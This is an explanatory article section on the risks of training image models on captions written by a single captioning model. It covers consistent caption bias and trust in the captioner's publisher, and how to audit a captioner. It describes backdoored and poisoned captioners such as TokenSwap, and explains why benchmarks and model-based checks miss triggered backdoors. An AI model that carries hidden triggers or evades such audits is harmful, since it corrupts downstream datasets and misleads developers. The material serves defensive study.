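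| | Scattered errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| False captions in total | 10 million | 10 million |
| Subjects affected | 20,000 | 200 |
| False captions per affected subject | 500 of 50,000 | 50,000 of 50,000 |
| Accuracy on random test images | 99% | 99% |

With scattered errors, each subject still has 49,500 correct captions, and the 500 false ones use so many different names that none appears often enough to compete with the true one. If the errors are consistent, the new model's training captions never give the right name for any of the 200 subjects. For example, if the subjects are all wild mushrooms and the captioner labels each one a champignon, 10 million captions contain the same mistake, and the model learns it as readily as it would learn the correct names.

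Collecting more images reduces the effect of scattered errors but not of consistent ones. Suppose the model learns a proportion *p* from *n* captions, such as the share of doctors who are women. The expected squared error of its estimate is roughly

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p-p)^2\big] = b^2+\frac{v}{n}$$

where *v* measures the chance variation between captions and *b* is the captioner's consistent error. The second term shrinks as *n* grows, and the first stays the same.

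Suppose half of the doctors pictured are women, and the captioner calls one in five of these women a nurse. Out of every 100 doctors, it calls 50 men and 40 women doctors, so women make up 44% of the doctors in the captions. Chance would typically shift that figure by about half a percentage point with 10,000 doctors and hardly at all with 10 million, but a larger dataset would still leave it at 44%.

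### Whom the developer trusts, before and after

A developer who trains on alt-text trusts millions of page authors. Most of them each write a tiny share of the captions, and their mistakes are largely unrelated. An attacker can gain more influence by buying expired domains, but usually controls only a tiny share of the images. If the developer replaces all the captions with generated ones, one model writes them all.

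The captioner's developers, the people who fine-tuned it and the site that distributes it could all have tampered with it. Page authors also retain some influence, because many captioners were trained on web text. For example, the captioner for DALL-E 3 used CLIP as its image encoder, and CLIP was trained on web captions. The captioner for *Xray-Visual Models* was trained on Facebook and Instagram videos. Poisoned data in a captioner's training set can change its descriptions of pictures the attacker never altered.

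Several developers may also depend on the same captioner. *i1* and JoyAI-Image, for example, both used captioners from the Qwen3-VL family and could share its flaws.

The best argument for trusting a single captioner is that a developer can test it, fix it and run it again. *BiasIG* fine-tuned InternVL on about 195,000 labelled faces, which raised its average accuracy on sex, race and age from 85.5% to 97.9%. *Xray-Visual* removed repetition from its captions by rewriting them with a small language model. Developers can't correct the millions of people who write web pages in this way. Recaptioning a whole dataset is expensive, but it corrects every instance of the error, including those the developer never found.

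The argument against moving trust to the captioner is that a missed flaw in it can affect the whole dataset. Fixing the captioner later doesn't fix models already trained on its captions, or copies of the captions that other developers have downloaded. Developers who use a commercial captioning service can report a problem, but they can't retrain the captioner themselves.

Replacing web captions looks worthwhile for developers who have the captioner's weights and know where its training data came from. It removes many easy attacks that any page author could attempt and introduces a smaller number that usually require access to the captioner or its training data. It looks much worse for someone who downloads a fine-tuned captioner from an unknown publisher. TokenSwap and the teacher model in Fu and colleagues' experiments show what such a publisher could hide in it.

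### Auditing a captioner

The easiest precaution is to use one fixed version of the captioner, record a cryptographic hash of its weights, and store that hash with every caption. This prevents anyone from quietly replacing the model during a long run. If someone later finds a flaw, the developer knows which captions to replace. But a hash can't reveal a flaw that was there from the start. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) similarly argues that signing models is probably not enough, because some models get their training data by querying other models and can pick up poison from them.

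Developers can also compare the captioner's output with captions written by people, but average scores are a poor way to find backdoors. An ordinary test set doesn't contain the attacker's trigger, however many images it has. In Fan and colleagues' attack, a standard 0-to-1 measure of overlap with human captions fell by only 0.005 to 0.034. Xu and colleagues' poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on two common question-answering benchmarks.

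A test set can reveal errors that need no trigger only if it includes the affected subject. If that subject appears in 0.04% of images, a random sample of 1,000 has a 33% chance of including it, and the developer would need about 7,500 images for a 95% chance. Choosing test images by subject makes more sense. The developer could start with subjects where a mistake would be dangerous or someone would profit from one, such as medicines, wild mushrooms and politicians.

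Some test sets already target particular biases. *BioPro* (2025) uses 3,410 COCO images in which a person's gender isn't clear and counts how often captions state one anyway. *Polytropos* (2026) compares model-written and museum descriptions of 230 cultural objects by giving both to the same image generator and scoring the pictures for cultural recognition. This test is more relevant to recaptioning than comparing the wording, because a caption can read well and still omit what makes an object recognizable.

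Backdoored captions can be difficult to catch by having another model check them. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether captions were natural and plausible. It flagged at least 97% of the captions from two older backdoors, which added or substituted a fixed phrase, but only 16% of TokenSwap's. When it was also given a human caption of the same picture for comparison, it flagged 57% of TokenSwap's captions and 11% of good ones. If an attacker had corrupted 100,000 captions out of a billion, this check would flag 57,000 of them along with about 114 million good captions. Telling GPT-4o-mini exactly what to look for raised detection to 100%, but a developer would need to know about the attack already to do that.

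A cheaper source of human captions is the alt-text that recaptioning replaced. The developer can keep it out of training but save it for checking the captioner. Sieve compares generated captions with alt-text to judge the alt-text, and the same comparison can help judge the captioner. Alt-text is often irrelevant or wrong, so a single disagreement doesn't mean much, but a pattern across thousands of pages is much more informative. If the alt-text of 10,000 images mentions Trump and the captioner calls most of the men Biden, the captioner is almost certainly at fault. An attacker who had poisoned the captioner would find such a pattern hard to hide, because other people wrote the alt-text.

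The comparison is less useful against a backdoor with a trigger, because the attacker may need only a few hundred triggered images and can write matching alt-text for them. Running a second, unrelated captioner on a small sample probably wouldn't find them either, because a random 1% of a billion images would include about three of 300 triggered images.

Agreement with the alt-text also can't rule out biases that the captioner and page authors share. If both tend to label female doctors as nurses, their descriptions will match but be wrong. To find such errors, the developer needs pictures of people whose occupations are known.
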